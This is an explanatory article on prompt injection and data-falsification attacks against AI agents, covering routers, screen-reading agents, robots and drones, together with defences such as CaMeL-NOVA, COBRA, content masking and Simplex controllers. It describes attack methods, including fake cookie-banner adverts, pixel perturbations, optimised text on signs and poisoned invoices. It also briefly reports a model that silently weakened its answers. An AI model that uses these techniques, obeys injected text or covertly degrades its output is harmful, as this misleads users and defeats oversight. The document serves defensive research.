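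A more reliable approach is to keep the attacker's words out of the routing decision. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends routing on information the application controls, such as the type of task, the customer's account tier and a fixed list of safety exceptions. It warns that users could otherwise put instructions to the router in their messages. Shafran and colleagues found that such instructions worked poorly on their scoring routers, but a general-purpose language model used as a router may be more likely to follow them.

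The invoice assistant could, for example, look up each supplier in the company's own register and send all invoices from foreign suppliers to the capable model. The wording of an invoice could not change that, but the router would fail to send the capable model an unusually complicated invoice from a domestic supplier. The company would also need to be careful when retraining the router on past decisions, because an attacker could send requests designed to bias the next version.

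Operators can also watch for users whose requests escalate unusually often, though an attacker can open new accounts. A spending cap limits the bill, but an attacker who uses up the budget can force honest users' difficult requests onto the small model. Giving both models the same narrow tools also helps. If neither can pay an account that isn't on file, an attacker gains less from choosing between them.

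### Restrictions against misuse

AI companies also restrict their most capable models to prevent misuse, where the user is the attacker and the model does what the user asks. In a hijacking the user is honest, so a restriction that works well against one of these threats can do almost nothing about the other.

OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra mainly target misuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classifies the model as the company's first at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one assessment, it built a chain of exploits that escaped a browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

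What Astra will do depends on the account:

- The broadly released version can review code for security problems and write patches, but refuses to create exploits that demonstrate a flaw, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports.
- For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.
- A small group of testers has full access. According to Fortune (2026), it includes the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme.
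- OpenAI plans to extend advanced access to more defenders through a programme named Daybreak Blue.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and account monitoring as further safeguards.

Anthropic hands some flagged requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets out what happens for two of its models:

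| Flagged subject | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | May fall back to Opus 4.8 | May fall back to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with potential for misuse | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Development of frontier language models | No fallback | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's internal reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. But when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, readers of its system card found that the model would quietly weaken its answers about cutting-edge AI development, which led to a backlash (Fortune, 2026). *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* contrasts this restriction with the announced categories, where Opus 4.8 took over and the user was told.

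Sending a harmful request to a weaker model makes sense only if that model has good safeguards of its own or isn't capable enough to do serious harm. Otherwise, fallback could repeat the problem in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where attackers wanted the weaker model because it refused less. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

The skill gap also varies by task. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reviews a reported case in which Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, so sending the request to a weaker model would not have prevented it. The restriction is more useful for work like Astra's browser attack, if weaker models can't do it.

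### Why an authorised user's agent is still exposed

Account checks don't help against injection, because the injected text arrives in the session of a user who has already passed them. Checks on the subject of a request help only if the injection concerns a restricted subject. If an invoice contains an instruction to pay a different bank account, the subject isn't hacking or biology, and any model that can make payments can carry out the instruction.

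Approved security staff may be more exposed to some injections because their work includes examining malicious code, which is untrusted input. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* explains that Daybreak Blue removes the system-level filters on cybersecurity requests because they also block legitimate defensive work. If instructions in a malicious file hijacked a defender's agent and directed it to attack another system, those filters would not block the request, though the model itself would still refuse some requests.

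As a separate safeguard, OpenAI uses classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. OpenAI designed them mainly for a model that exceeds its authority without a malicious user, but they could also help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent may behave in much the same way. *Path to Astra* gives no results for this use.

Anthropic's fallback system may also let an outsider influence which model handles a conversation. Its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services, and Anthropic says that content the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. An email from a stranger that resembles a request for an exploit might therefore move the recipient's conversation from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until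 the user switches back, and the same email may trigger another fallback if it is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, but then a flagged conversation pauses instead. In Anthropic's API, the request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback, so one email might interrupt an unattended agent.

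## What happens when the reader looks at a screen?

A planner can commit to a call like `bank.pay(account, amount)` before anyone opens an invoice, because that call does the same thing every time. Many payment systems offer no such function, so an agent has to look at the screen, click and type, as an employee would. A computer-use agent does this in a loop. It takes a screenshot, a vision-language model (one that accepts images as well as text) chooses an action, and software performs the click or keystroke.

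This loop is hard to divide between a reader and a planner because the next action depends on what the screen shows, such as whether the user is logged in or a pop-up covers the page. The effect of a click also depends on the page. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) point out in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* that a click at the same coordinates can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, and that the buttons for later steps may appear only after the agent completes earlier ones. A planner that can't see the screen therefore can't predict which clicks the task will need, and a security rule can't separate safe clicks from dangerous ones by their coordinates.

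The screen can also change between the screenshot and the click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average gap of 6.51 seconds on tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic desktop work. One of Xu's attacks, which changes the active window during the gap, redirected every click even though the screenshot had shown nothing unusual. Xu's defence checks the screen again just before each click, but it missed almost every change to a web page's underlying structure that didn't alter its appearance. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) adds that when an attacker makes an agent misread the screen, the result can look like one of the agent's ordinary mistakes. A log of clicks may therefore not reveal the attack.

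### A fake cookie banner

Suppose a user asks for this month's weather forecast for Manchester. A planner that hasn't seen the screen can still predict that a weather site may ask for consent to cookies, so it includes a step like this:

```
screen = describe_screen()
if verify(screen, "a cookie banner is visible"):
    button = find("the button that accepts cookies")
    click(button)
```

An advertiser on the site might place an advert telling the agent to open the user's email and forward a password. The reader may try to follow this instruction, but it can only return a description, a verdict or a pair of coordinates, and the plan has no step that opens email. The agent takes only planned actions, so control-flow integrity holds.

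The advertiser could instead make the advert look like a cookie banner. The reader then reports that a banner is visible and returns the coordinates of the fake "Accept" button, and the agent clicks it and lands on the advertiser's site. The agent has followed its plan, so control-flow integrity holds, but data-flow integrity has failed because the advert made the branch's condition true and supplied the coordinates of the click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) named this kind of attack branch steering.

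Control-flow integrity also guarantees less on a screen than it does with named tools. A text agent's plan limits it to calls such as `bank.pay`, while a screen agent's plan limits it to calls such as `click`, and whoever controls the coordinates decides what the click does. Piet and colleagues object that, in the design Foerster's group built, a misled reader can turn a planned click into an unplanned operation without changing the program.

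### Planning without seeing the screen

That design, CaMeL-NOVA, adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents. It works as follows:

1. The planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, and writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects.
2. When the program runs, a vision model acts as the reader and describes the screen.
3. Another model call compares the description with a condition from the plan and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
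4. The interpreter follows the branch for that answer. If the branch contains a click, the reader supplies the coordinates.

The reader's answers go into the program's variables and never reach the planner. Foerster and colleagues call the routine observe, verify, act. Their standing instructions to the planner also include advice on recurring chores, such as checking whether a browser is open, dismissing a cookie banner or retrying a failed click.

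The plans are long because they cover every likely situation. The table compares per-plan averages for CaMeL on AgentDojo, where agents use named tools, and on OSWorld.

| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, without the routine | OSWorld, CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a reader's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

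About half the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that don't run on a given occasion. They are worth having, because on a set of 60 tasks the agent solved 35 within three attempts with the routine and 11 without it. But they also weaken security. An average plan has about 24 points where an answer derived from the screen decides what happens next (last row of the table), and an attacker who controls part of the screen may be able to influence each of them.

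### How many tasks survive

Foerster and colleagues first ran three models on OSWorld without separation, with at most 15 steps per task. They then tested each model as the reader in CaMeL-NOVA on the tasks it had solved. Two of the models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and OpenCUA-32B, are open models with about 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

| Reader | Tasks solved without separation | Solved with CaMeL-NOVA, one attempt | Solved within five attempts |
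|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 60 | 25 (41.7%) | 39 (65.0%) |
| OpenCUA-32B | 76 | 22 (28.9%) | 48 (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 109 | 31 (28.4%) | 62 (56.9%) |

Researchers call the last two measures pass@1 and pass@5. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. It is an upper bound on what a user would get, because it assumes someone can pick out the successful attempt. OSWorld has scripts that check the outcome of each task, but a user's computer doesn't. Outside a test, failed attempts can also have consequences. If the first attempt pays the wrong supplier, a correct payment on the fourth attempt doesn't undo it.

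The study's headline claims are that its design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance and improves a small model's by up to 19%. Both figures compare several attempts with separation to one without. Claude retained 57% with five attempts and 28% with one. The 19% is the relative difference between UI-TARS's 29.0% within three attempts with separation and its 24.4% in one attempt without it. Both scores also include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check and counts as successes. On the 339 tasks OSWorld can check, UI-TARS solved 60 in one attempt without separation. With CaMeL-NOVA, it solved 51 in one attempt and 77 within three.

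However, the choice of test sets makes separation look worse than it is. Each set contains only tasks that the model had just solved, and it would probably have failed some of them on a second run even without any defence.

The choice of reader mattered much less than the choice of planner. All three readers solved between 65.0% and 68.3% of UI-TARS's 60 tasks within five attempts. Foerster and colleagues also tried nine planners on 17 tasks, with UI-TARS as the reader and up to five attempts. GPT-5 solved 12 tasks, Grok-4 solved 10, and the other seven planners solved between 4 and 6. Weaker planners left out fallbacks for unexpected screens, and three of them wrote nearly the same plan every time, so retrying helped little. Seventeen tasks is a small sample, and GPT-5's lead came entirely from retries, since it solved three tasks on the first attempt while Grok-4 solved five. Still, both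 results suggest that a small model can do the reading without losing many tasks if a capable model does the planning.

On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the paid models cost $5.40 for up to five attempts at all 17. A version built on Fides, which plans one step at a time, used 29.6 times as many tokens and cost $76.07, because it sends the planner the full history at every step. On the 60-task set, its success rate within five attempts was similar to CaMeL-NOVA's. The Fides version also needed looser rules, because its planner had to read the yes-or-no verdicts about the screen to choose a branch. The researchers therefore capped the number of steps and the number of times the planner could query the same value.

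### Why second opinions didn't stop branch steering

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's policies on tool calls because these need tools with a fixed meaning. They tried two redundancy checks instead. One compares the reader's answer with the page's document object model (DOM), the browser's structured list of the elements on the page. The other uses an independent vision model to check the answer against the screenshot. If a check finds a mismatch, the agent stops.

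The researchers then attacked the system through banner adverts. One attack, a fake cookie banner, is practical because nearly every plan for a web task includes an early check for a cookie banner, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the task. In a simple image advert, the DOM labels the region as an advertisement, and the DOM check can detect that the "cookie banner" lies inside it. In a richer format, the advertiser writes the markup, so the label can disappear and the DOM itself describes a cookie banner.

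The DOM check flagged the simple version in 6 of 10 runs, and the combined checks flagged the richer version in 5 of 10. On 17 ordinary tasks, the DOM check alone raised four false alarms and the combined checks raised three. Nearly all of these were triggered by genuine cookie banners that a checker misclassified as fake. Stricter instructions to the checkers would catch more attacks but also stop more ordinary tasks.

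The other attack altered the pixels of an advert so that the reader misread the rest of the page. In the published example, a single demonstration against UI-TARS, the plan called for a link to a database of natural products. The reader returned the coordinates of a link to one particular drug and explained that the drug was a natural product. Neither check found anything wrong, because the agent never clicked the advert, the DOM was accurate, and the explanation matched the request. The search for suitable pixels used the model's internal calculations, which attackers can access by running an open model themselves. A company that saves money by using a small open model as its reader therefore also lets attackers develop the attack on their own copy.

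Both checks fail because they rely on additional models to judge material that the attacker helped produce, and a well-made fake in that material can be indistinguishable from the real thing.

How much harm an attacker can do depends on the agent's plan. One wrong answer from the reader is enough to send the agent to a hostile site or make its task fail. Stealing money is harder. The user's task must already include a payment, the user must be logged in, and the attacker must falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the positions of the recipient field and the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends data. These conditions rarely hold for someone checking the weather, but an agent that pays invoices on screen is logged in and making payments every day, so an attacker who wants to steal money only has to falsify the answers.

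### Giving clicks a meaning

A click on a button marked "Approve loan" causes the browser to send a request such as `POST /loans/{id}/approve`. Software can read that request and compare it with a rule, whatever the button looked like. COBRA builds on this. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, describe a system that attaches constraints to each branch of the plan and enforces them on the network:

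1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If a critical value is missing, such as the recipient of a payment, COBRA asks the user for it before starting.
2. Ordinary code finds the branches in the program. The planner then lists the sites, operations and values that each branch may use. Nothing from the screen has reached it at this point.
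3. The reader looks at the screen and returns answers in a format fixed in advance, such as a number or a date. The interpreter picks the branch and activates its constraints.
4. Two proxies (programs that outgoing messages must pass through) compare each web request and tool call with the active constraints, and block any that don't match. When the program leaves a branch, that branch's permissions end.

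One proxy handles web traffic, and the other handles calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which services offer tools to agents. Checking both prevents an attacker from having the agent use a tool to perform an operation that COBRA blocks on a web page.

For the weather task, the constraints would allow the weather site and some common infrastructure domains. A click on the fake cookie banner would send a request to the advertiser's site, which the proxy would block. For an invoice, the constraints could fix the supplier's account and cap the amount, so a false reading of the screen couldn't raise the payment above the cap.

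COBRA doesn't provide data-flow integrity in the strict sense. An advert can still make the reader falsely report a cookie banner, which triggers the branch that handles one. The constraints limit what each branch can do, so a false answer can only lead to actions the plan allows in that branch. The protection depends on how narrow the constraints are.

### What STEER-Bench measures

Zingrillo and colleagues also built STEER-Bench, a benchmark of 101 tasks that range from bank transfers to changes in a patient's dosage. Some tasks appear in several versions, for a total of 199 attack cases. The attacker may change a value in an otherwise authorised request, redirect the request to another site, or try to use a permission that should have expired.

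| System | Attack cases | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent (UI-TARS-1.5-7B) | 74 | 94.4% |
| Plain separation (GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS reads) | 74 | 89.5% |
| COBRA (GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS reads) | 199 | 0% |

The standard and plainly separated agents faced only 74 cases because they lack features that the other cases require, such as MCP tools. On the same tasks without an attack, COBRA kept 97% of the plain system's utility. It blocked a legitimate action in 4 of 138 runs, always where constraints changed between branches or built up across nested ones.

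The small gap between 94.4% and 89.5% is the most informative result. The benchmark consists almost entirely of attacks that falsify data, and separating the planner from the reader does little against those. This doesn't show that separation is useless against other attacks. On OS-Harm, an existing benchmark that includes attempts to inject instructions, the plain system and COBRA each stopped all 51 attacks.

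The 0% needs more caution, because the researchers designed the benchmark to test COBRA's own components. Each of its nine groups of attacks targets one component, and an attack counts as successful if the harmful action breaks the constraints active at that moment. When they switched off the targeted component, 55% to 100% of the attacks in each group succeeded, and 87.6% did overall. This is good evidence that each component works as intended and that none is redundant, but much weaker evidence about attacks the designers didn't think of.

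They also assume an attacker who knows how COBRA works but can't see the plan or adapt to it. Foerster's group, which overlaps with the COBRA team, assumed that an attacker could roughly predict the plan. They had some success predicting it themselves, because most plans handle cookies in much the same way. The comparison with a standard agent uses a small model, and a frontier model might resist more of the attacks.

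### What the network checks can't see

To limit individual operations on a website, COBRA needs an agent sitemap, which lists the requests the site accepts and the fields in each one. Few sites publish one. Without it, COBRA can only restrict which sites the agent contacts.

Zingrillo and colleagues tested COBRA with and without sitemaps on WASP, a benchmark of injections on copies of GitLab and Reddit. In one case, the user wants to comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection tries to add a deploy key, which would give its holder access to the code. Both requests go to the same site. Without sitemaps, COBRA blocked the five of 19 attacks that contacted another site, and the other 14 succeeded. With sitemaps, it blocked all 19. The count excludes two other WASP attacks because they used the same request as the user's task and differed only in the meaning of the text they posted.

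The coarser rule would probably also miss the pixel attack on the drug site, because both links lead to pages on the same site. A sitemap might not help either if the plan allows the agent to open any page about a drug.

Writing sitemaps by hand takes a lot of work, so the researchers built a tool that crawls a site and drafts one. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks from one benchmark and 18 of 26 from another. Someone still has to review the draft, because COBRA can't constrain a field that the sitemap omits. COBRA then stores a fingerprint of the version the user approved and no longer treats the sitemap as trusted if anything in it changes.

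Some effects leave no trace in the request at all:

- A compromised tool server can receive the correct call and do something else. In MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tool descriptions, COBRA blocked all 1,210 attacks that changed the tool or its arguments. In another 13, the harmful call was identical to the honest one.
- Two comments sent to the same address can differ only in whether they are offensive.
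- A checkout request may contain item numbers but no price. COBRA then has to take the price from the screen, where an advert could display a false one.
- A mail program may send messages through a channel other than the web, and a desktop program can write straight to the disk. The proxies inspect neither.

### The cost in tasks and money

Zingrillo and colleagues measured utility on 361 tasks from OSWorld-MCP, a version of OSWorld that also offers MCP tools. A task counts as completed if any of up to five attempts succeeds.

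| System | Tasks completed | Planner tokens per task | Reader tokens per task | Price per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 85 (23.5%) | – | – | Run locally |
| COBRA: GPT-5 plans, UI-TARS reads | 133 (36.8%) | 73,000 | 258,000 | $0.332 |
| Kimi K2.5 alone | 152 (42.1%) | – | – | $0.081 |
| COBRA: Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 92 (25.5%) | 63,000 | 36,000 | $0.129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 alone | 184 (51.0%) | – | – | $0.291 |
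| COBRA: Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 140 (38.8%) | 93,000 | 126,000 | $0.627 |

The prices aren't directly comparable because those for models working alone cover one attempt, while COBRA's cover every attempt until the task succeeds, up to a limit of five. The prices also exclude the cost of hardware for models that the researchers ran themselves. In the configuration with GPT-5, the reader used 78% of the tokens, but the planner accounted for the whole 33-cent bill.

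The rise from 23.5% to 36.8% could come from adding GPT-5 to a system that had only a small model, so the pairs that use the same model throughout are a better test of separation. With separation, Sonnet 5 completed about 24% fewer tasks, and Kimi K2.5 about 39% fewer. The effect varied by application. In spreadsheets, Sonnet 5 completed 35 of 47 tasks alone but only 14 with COBRA, perhaps because the right step often depends on cells that the planner can't see. In the code editor VS Code, it completed 14 of 23 tasks alone and 18 with COBRA.

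These tasks had no sitemaps, so COBRA enforced only the coarser rule about which sites the agent may contact. The utility figures were therefore measured in the setting where 14 of 19 WASP attacks succeeded. Stricter rules could block more legitimate steps, but a sitemap also gives the planner a list of available operations, which might help it write better plans.

The results again favour a small reader and a capable planner. With GPT-5 as the planner, switching the reader from the 7-billion-parameter OpenCUA to the 32-billion version raised the number of completed tasks only from 117 to 120. GPT-5 with UI-TARS as the reader came within seven tasks of Sonnet 5 as both planner and reader, for about half the price. Small models did badly as planners in a 20-task trial. UI-TARS completed two tasks and OpenCUA-32B one, compared with six for GPT-5, and some of the small models' programs were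 not valid code.

GPT-5 and UI-TARS completed only 78 tasks (21.6%) on the first attempt, which matters most for actions that can't be undone. Having GPT-5 write five plans and merge them into one with more fallbacks raised this to 105 (29.1%) and cost $0.59 per task. The extra fallbacks would also give an attacker more branches to steer, although COBRA attaches constraints to those too.

### Hiding part of the page or avoiding it

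The planner may not need to be completely blind. A web page mixes material from its owner, such as menus and buttons, with reviews, messages and adverts from other people. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, replace the other people's material with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. A fake cookie banner inside an advert would appear to the agent as a box marked "advertisement". The agent can then work step by step as usual. If it needs something from a hidden region, it asks a reader that can return only answers of a specified data type.

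On ten purpose-built websites, masking preserved the agents' success rates and multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84. The guarantee depends on an honest site owner and on correct labels for every part of the page. Nikolić and colleagues labeled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand with only 15 to 30 rules per site. They also had a language model infer the labels from page structure with the content removed. Its labels mostly matched human ones, but if it missed one region, the agent would see the attacker's text. The typed answers can also be false, as they can with text agents.

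Piet and colleagues would prefer agents to avoid using the screen wherever possible. They propose giving each website a set of named operations with documented effects, so that a planner can write `add_to_cart(item)` instead of a click. They examined the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of shopping, forum and coding sites, and judged that the plan for every task could be fixed in advance if those operations existed. For 81% of the tasks, the program wouldn't need a language model while it ran.

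Some of the same researchers then built such an agent, Baya. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, report results on 581 WebArena tasks, averaged over three models:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Price per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent using the browser | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |
| Standard agent using the browser and named operations | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
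| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |

Separation improved utility here, unlike in the OSWorld results. Part of the gain comes from the named operations, but Baya also beat the standard agent that had the same operations. Writing and testing a whole program before acting seems to suit language models when the program's building blocks have clear meanings. The planner can revise a failed program up to three times, using error messages that must not contain any content from the site.

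None of the 84 WASP attacks in the test affected Baya. Attacks changed the behaviour of the standard agent with only a browser in 25.5% of cases, and of the one that also had named operations in 16.2%. However, attackers reached their final goal in only one of the 12 combinations of model, site and standard agent, and in only 5.6% of cases there. Baya therefore prevented little harm in this test. Chow and colleagues also leave data-flow attacks out of scope, so a seller's text could still trick a Baya program into buying a counterfeit.

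They built the operations for each site by hand, and someone would have to maintain them as the sites change. The reported prices don't include that work. They couldn't compare Baya with CaMeL-NOVA because CaMeL-NOVA's published code runs on OSWorld, not WebArena. Many of OSWorld's tasks take place in desktop programs such as spreadsheets and image editors, where there may be no page to mask and no web request to check.

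## Does the argument hold for robots and vehicles?

A robot acts by moving, so a proxy has no web request to check against a rule. Its untrusted input is whatever its sensors pick up, and on a public street anyone can change that by putting up a poster. Many new robots divide the work between a small, fast model and a large, slow one. This resembles a tiered design, but it has a different purpose and doesn't keep untrusted input away from the large model.

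### Two speeds, one set of cameras

Figure's *Helix* describes a control system for humanoid robots that the company released in February 2025. It consists of two neural networks:

- System 2 is a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It takes in camera images, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and the user's command, and it updates 7 to 9 times a second.
- System 1 has 80 million parameters. It receives the same images and positions, and sets targets for the whole upper body 200 times a second.

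System 2 sends System 1 a latent vector, a list of numbers that encodes what the robot should do. System 1 uses the most recent vector and takes 22 to 29 actions before the next one arrives. Figure says it split the systems because vision-language models are general but slow, while the networks that normally control robots are fast but narrow. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar structure. A vision-language module interprets the scene and the instruction, and a diffusion transformer (a network that builds its output by refining random noise) generates the movements.

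The Dual LLM pattern shields the planner from the untrusted input that the reader sees. In Helix both networks see the whole scene, so an attacker who can place something in front of the cameras reaches both. The latent vector doesn't prevent this, because Figure trained the two networks together and the vector has no labelled field for "cup" or "stop" that ordinary software could check. The vector may also carry a lot of information. If it held 1,000 16-bit numbers, it could carry 16,000 bits, about ten times as much as a 100-token free-text summary.

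Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a third network, System 0, for balance and coordination. It has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second. It receives joint states and body motion but no images, so a poster can't affect it directly. However, it carries out System 1's targets, so if the other networks have picked the wrong object, System 0 will keep the robot upright while it fetches that object.

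Figure announced the next version, Helix 2.5, on 17 September 2026. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), Figure trained it from scratch on data about human behaviour, whereas Helix 02 started from an existing vision-language model. It is unclear whether the new version keeps the two speeds. A model that has learned less from written text might be worse at reading signs and so less likely to obey them, but this is untested speculation.

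In a controlled comparison, the new training raised the share of household tasks completed from 9% to 56%. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are company figures without independent peer review. The robot still failed 44% of the tasks with no attacker involved, so an attack could be mistaken for an ordinary error, as it can with screen agents.

### Altered objects and readable signs

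An attacker can alter an object or signal so that a robot misrecognises it. Researchers have misled lane-keeping systems with patterns of dirt on the road, and fed false points to LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser. An attacker can also write words where the robot's camera will see them. A vision-language model can read the words and may treat them as an instruction or a fact. A simple object detector can't read, so this attack doesn't work on it. A two-speed robot may be exposed to both attacks, because altered patterns could mislead its fast network and words could mislead its slow one.

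*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks that use words on signs. The attacker can only display a sign, and can't touch the vehicle or break into its software. But the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions, and can test signs on the same vision-language model beforehand. A language model first proposes short phrases, using each one's performance on a set of images to improve later proposals. An optimiser then searches for the combination of phrase and colours that works across all the images, so the sign should also work from viewpoints the attacker hasn't seen.

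They tested the signs on four systems:

- A drone that has to make an emergency landing chooses between two roofs. The attacker puts a sign on the unsafe one.
- DriveLM, a driving agent, decides what a car should do from six camera images. In one scene the car is waiting while pedestrians cross.
- CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, looks for a particular police car. The attacker labels a different car.
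- A small physical robot car has another vehicle blocking its way. The attacker puts a printed sign on the obstacle or beside it.

The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, without and with the sign. The first three rows use images that were not used to design the signs.

| Test | GPT-4o | InternVL2.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
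| DriveLM | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

These figures count the models' decisions. In a separate flight simulation, where the model's decision controlled the drone, a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the safe roof. In the robot car test, GPT-4o identified that driving forward could cause a collision, then output a command to go forward because the sign suggested it was safe.

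CloudTrack is itself a tiered system. A detector finds all the cars in view, and a vision-language model then checks which one fits the description. The detector passes on each car's image, including anything the attacker has added, so the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car reached the second model. The first tier reduces the second model's workload but doesn't protect it from those words.

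As with branch steering, typed answers wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because the models were already choosing from a short list, such as left or right, yes or no, or a few driving actions. Typed answers would stop the attack in Burbano and colleagues' opening example, in which a criminal holds up a sign to make a police drone reboot in mid-air.

The signs worked better on GPT-4o than on the small InternVL model, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's superior text recognition. But the smaller model wasn't safer overall, because it gave the attacker's answer much more often when there was no sign. The test compared only one model from each of two developers, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Both models are also old now, and newer ones may resist signs better.

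Attackers may not need the full optimisation. When Burbano and colleagues put the phrases from the first stage on plain signs with naive colours, GPT-4o still gave the attacker's answer 25.5% of the time in the landing test and 86.5% of the time in the CloudTrack test. The attack was also demonstrated in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English, which could hide it from some bystanders.

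A robot could ignore all the text it sees, but a car has to understand road signs and the boards that road workers hold up. A robot could instead accept instructions only from people it can authenticate. Burbano and colleagues think this can work in a household, which has few users, but not on a public street or in a disaster zone.

### How errors spread between agents

A system with several agents might seem safer, since one agent could catch another's mistake. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a system with one coordinating agent and six specialists. They named their set of attacks HAM3. The agents answered questions about photographs and didn't control a robot, but the study compares attacks on three layers that a robot team would also have:

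- Perception attacks alter the photograph, the question or both.
- Communication attacks impersonate agents, falsify shared memory, or leave agents waiting for each other.
- Reasoning attacks insert false steps into the agents' reasoning, replace their tools with fakes or tamper with their assigned roles.

The success rates below are for agents that use ReAct, a method that alternates between reasoning and acting. They count only questions the system answered correctly when not under attack. The last column shows how often several agents made the same or compatible errors across the whole experiment.

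| Layer | Best attack, Qwen 7B | Average, Qwen 7B | Average, GPT-4o | Errors shared by several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 60.8% | 54.6% | 42.0% | 58.8% |
| Communication | 65.0% | 57.8% | 42.9% | 49.8% |
| Reasoning | 78.3% | 64.8% | 51.9% | 58.4% |

Reasoning was the weakest layer on average for all five models and all three reasoning methods. There were two exceptions in individual settings, both with Qwen models that planned first and then acted, where making the agents wait for each other succeeded more often than any reasoning attack. Zhou and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that reasoning attacks had the highest success rate in every setting.

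The attacks in the ranking also require very different access. An attacker can insert a false reasoning step only by writing into the agents' reasoning, which a stranger with a poster can't do. The attack most like a poster alters only the photograph, and it succeeded 57.7% of the time against Qwen 7B and 41.8% against GPT-4o. Reasoning was the most fragile layer once an attacker had reached it, but perception is the easiest layer for strangers to reach on a robot in public.

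Several agents shared errors from perception attacks about as often as they shared errors from reasoning attacks, probably because the specialists all worked from the same altered photograph. In a robot, a second model that uses the same camera may therefore not be an independent check. Having the agents review their own work helped somewhat. With Qwen 7B, it reduced the success rate of inserted reasoning steps from 78.3% to 61.7%.

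### A simple controller that can overrule the model

Control engineers have an older method for using a component they can't fully trust. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A decision module checks that a simple backup controller could still bring the machine to safety from its current state. If the complex controller is about to move the machine into a state where the backup couldn't do so, the backup takes over. Engineers use the broader term runtime assurance for designs that monitor a complex component and override it when necessary.

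Like the OpenSSH design, this approach limits the consequences of whatever the exposed component does, so it doesn't depend on keeping an attacker's words away from the complex controller.

Take a delivery drone whose vision-language model chooses the route and, in an emergency, a place to land. The engineers add a fixed landing controller with a list of surveyed landing sites, and a map of areas the drone must not enter. Ten times a second, the decision module checks whether

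d > vT + v²/(2a) + e

Here d is the distance to the nearest forbidden area, v is the highest speed the drone could reach before the next check, T is the time between checks, a is the deceleration the drone can guarantee in the strongest permitted wind, and e is the largest error in its estimated position. With v = 10 m/s, T = 0.1 s, a = 4 m/s² and e = 1.5 m, the right-hand side is 1 + 12.5 + 1.5 = 15 m. If the forbidden area is 15 m away or less, the landing controller takes over, brakes and flies to a surveyed site.

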